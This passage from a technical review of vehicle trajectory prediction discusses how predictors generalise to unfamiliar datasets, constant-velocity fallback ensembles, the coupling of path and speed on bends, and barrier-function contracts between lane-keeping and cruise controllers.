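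A dynamics layer doesn't rule out the switching rule (drive straight whenever there is a lead vehicle), even if the network outputs steering angle. A vehicle can physically drive straight on at a bend while braking, and the network can predict this by setting the steering angle to zero. Excluding the rule requires withholding information about the lead vehicle from the part of the network that predicts steering. The dynamics model that Winkelmann and colleagues proposed would therefore also need this restriction.

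Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, tested a network containing a bicycle model on unfamiliar cities. They trained it on recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it on Boston and Singapore, and in a second experiment trained it on Waymo data and tested it on the nuPlan dataset. They report clearly lower errors than competing predictors in both tests. However, the network predicts the turning rate, and later layers can change the trajectory the bicycle model produces. They also trained half of the map features to work across cities, so the improvement doesn't come from the dynamics alone.

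More built-in structure generally seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee good results. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) compares three predictors that did about equally well on data similar to their training data. When trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, the smallest and most structured model did best. It was also the best when trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, but all three did poorly, even though the Waymo training set is larger.

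### Falling back on a simple rule

Engineers can also keep the learned predictor as it is and add a simple rule for the cases where it fails. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) pairs a rule that assumes constant velocity with MTR or, in other tests, with a similar model called Wayformer. Another neural network, the *routing function*, scores both forecasts for each scene, and the system uses the higher-scoring one.

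The routing function is trained alongside the predictor. For each example, training compares both forecasts with the true path and adjusts the routing function to score the more accurate one higher. The predictor is inaccurate early in training, so the routing function learns from many bad forecasts as well as good ones.

They then tested the system on a dataset it had not trained on. The table gives the minADE in metres:

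| Training data | Test data | MTR | Constant velocity | Ensemble | MTR trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Argoverse | 6.85 | 3.27 | 3.05 | 0.41 |
| Argoverse | Waymo | 5.03 | 6.57 | 4.41 | 0.75 |

On Argoverse, the ensemble's error was 56% lower than MTR's, but most of that reduction came from the constant-velocity rule. Choosing between the forecasts reduced the rule's error by only another 7%. On the Waymo data, the constant-velocity rule did worse than MTR, and the ensemble's error was 12% lower than MTR's. One reason for the difference is that the Waymo dataset over-represents road users that don't move straight ahead at constant speed, as *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

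The ensemble's advantage over MTR grew from 4.1% one step ahead to 57.3% at 80 steps. On entirely familiar data, the ensemble did slightly worse than MTR because the routing function sometimes picked the wrong forecast. Li and colleagues also tried switching to constant velocity whenever the forecasts from three separately trained copies of MTR differed too much. In both directions, the error was larger than with the better of the two forecasts alone.

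The ensemble can only choose between the forecasts it receives, which seriously limits it in the combined scenario. In the earlier example of a car that brakes on a gentle bend, the car ended at (49.7, 4.9). Constant velocity predicts (60, 0), which is 11.4 metres off, and the switching rule predicts (50, 0), which is 4.9 metres off, so even a perfect routing function couldn't do better than 4.9 metres. Zong and colleagues also criticise the system because it may have to choose between two poor forecasts on an unfamiliar turn. A rule that follows the lane would help more, and Li and colleagues mention that more complex rules are possible.

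A later result supports keeping a simple rule available. In *CAMNet* (2025), predictors trained on Argoverse 2 did worse than a constant-velocity rule on a new dataset of messages broadcast by vehicles. After further training on the new data, the paper's own model did better than the rule.

### Path and speed affect each other

The main objection to separating path and speed is that drivers choose them together. A car's sideways acceleration on a bend is

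$$a_y = \kappa v^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature, or one divided by the radius. The simulated lanes include bends with a radius of about 50 metres, and some LK drives take them at a constant 16 metres per second. That gives a sideways acceleration of 5.1 metres per second squared. The nuPlan benchmark classifies anything above 4 as high if it lasts at least half a second, and staying below that limit would mean slowing to about 14 metres per second. Many human drivers would probably slow down further.

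Changing the coordinates doesn't remove this effect. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) converts recorded traffic to lane coordinates but still excludes every point where the road's radius was below 1,000 metres, because the bend could affect how people drive.

Planners that ignore the connection between path and speed can make dangerous mistakes. *ReflexDiffusion* (2026) attributes failures at high sideways acceleration to planned speeds that don't suit the curvature of the planned path. *AlignDrive* (2026) warns that if a network predicts the path and a timed trajectory independently, the trajectory may avoid a collision that the same speeds would cause on the separately predicted path. It proposes predicting the path first, then using it as an input to predict the distance travelled along it.

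On ACC and LK drives, that solution would again let the part of the model that predicts speed, which would now receive the path, learn that a bend means constant speed. Removing the road from its input prevents this mistake, but also prevents the model from learning that drivers slow down for bends.

### What the two controllers must guarantee each other

Control engineers have studied the same combination, asking how separately designed steering and cruise controllers can work safely together. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) proves that they can, under stated assumptions.

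Speed affects steering in two ways. It changes how the car responds to the steering wheel, and it determines how quickly the car has to turn, since a bend of radius $R$ requires a turning rate of $v/R$. In the other direction, the car's forward acceleration includes a term equal to its sideways velocity times its turning rate. Xu and colleagues handle these effects with a *contract*, in which each controller may rely on what the other guarantees. With the values from their simulation, it looks like this:

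| Controller | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Speed of 15 to 30 m/s, and a road that requires a turning rate of at most 0.1 rad/s | At most 0.9 m from the lane centre, with limits on sideways velocity, heading error and turning rate |
| Cruise control | An effect of at most 0.3 m/s² from sideways motion, and a lead vehicle that brakes or accelerates at no more than a quarter of gravity | Speed of 15 to 30 m/s, and a gap of at least 1.8 seconds plus 0.1 m |

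To keep these guarantees, each controller uses a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive inside a safe set of states and zero at its edge. The controller may only choose actions for which

$$\dot{h} \geq -\gamma h$$

Here $\gamma$ is a positive constant, unrelated to the path above. With $\gamma = 2$, as in the simulation, $h$ may fall by at most 1 per second when it is 0.5, but by only 0.1 per second when it is 0.05, so $h$ can approach zero but never cross it. Within this limit, each controller stays as close as it can to its normal goal, such as the speed the driver has set. If that speed would make the gap too small, keeping the gap takes priority.

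According to the theorem, a car that starts inside both safe sets will always stay in its lane and keep its distance. The proof uses simplified equations of motion, but the controllers also kept the car within all the limits when tested in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, on a road whose curvature changed abruptly.

The guarantee covers only part of ordinary driving. It excludes stopping behind another car, and most of the starting speeds in the 2023 experiment (8 to 16 metres per second) are below its range. It covers a bend with a radius of 250 metres at 25 metres per second but not at 30, where the car must turn at 0.12 radians per second. The contract doesn't require the cruise controller to slow down for such a bend.

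The theorem helps a predictor more with the path than with the speed. If a car has these controllers and meets the assumptions, a forecast that puts it on the lane centre is at most 0.9 metres off to the side, even if the predictor has never trained on a combined drive. But many speeds leave a safe gap, so the guarantee doesn't determine how far along the lane the car will be.

The contract is also a reason to add drives through empty bends at changing speed to the LK data. The lane-keeping controller has to work at every speed the cruise controller might produce, so a predictor that learns steering from LK drives should train on all of those speeds.

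### What must still come from combined drives

Building the separation of path and speed into the model could supply nearly everything that was missing for the simulated car. This prediction is based on the simulator's design, and rerunning the 2023 experiment in lane coordinates would be a fairly easy way to test it.

A built-in rule could also account for part of the effect of bends on human drivers' speed. One model could learn from drives on empty roads how fast people take each bend, and another could learn from straight roads how they follow a lead vehicle. The predictor could then use the lower of the two speeds. If a driver would take an empty bend at 14 metres per second but the lead vehicle is travelling at 12, the forecast would be 12.

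Separate drives can't show whether people combine the two speeds this way, or how much the gap they leave to the car ahead changes on a bend. The predictor has to learn this change from combined drives. At 12 metres per second, a gap of 3 seconds instead of 2 puts the car 12 metres further back. Because the path and basic following behaviour are already built in, the predictor might need fewer than the 200 combined drives that VectorNet trained on, but no experiment has measured how many.
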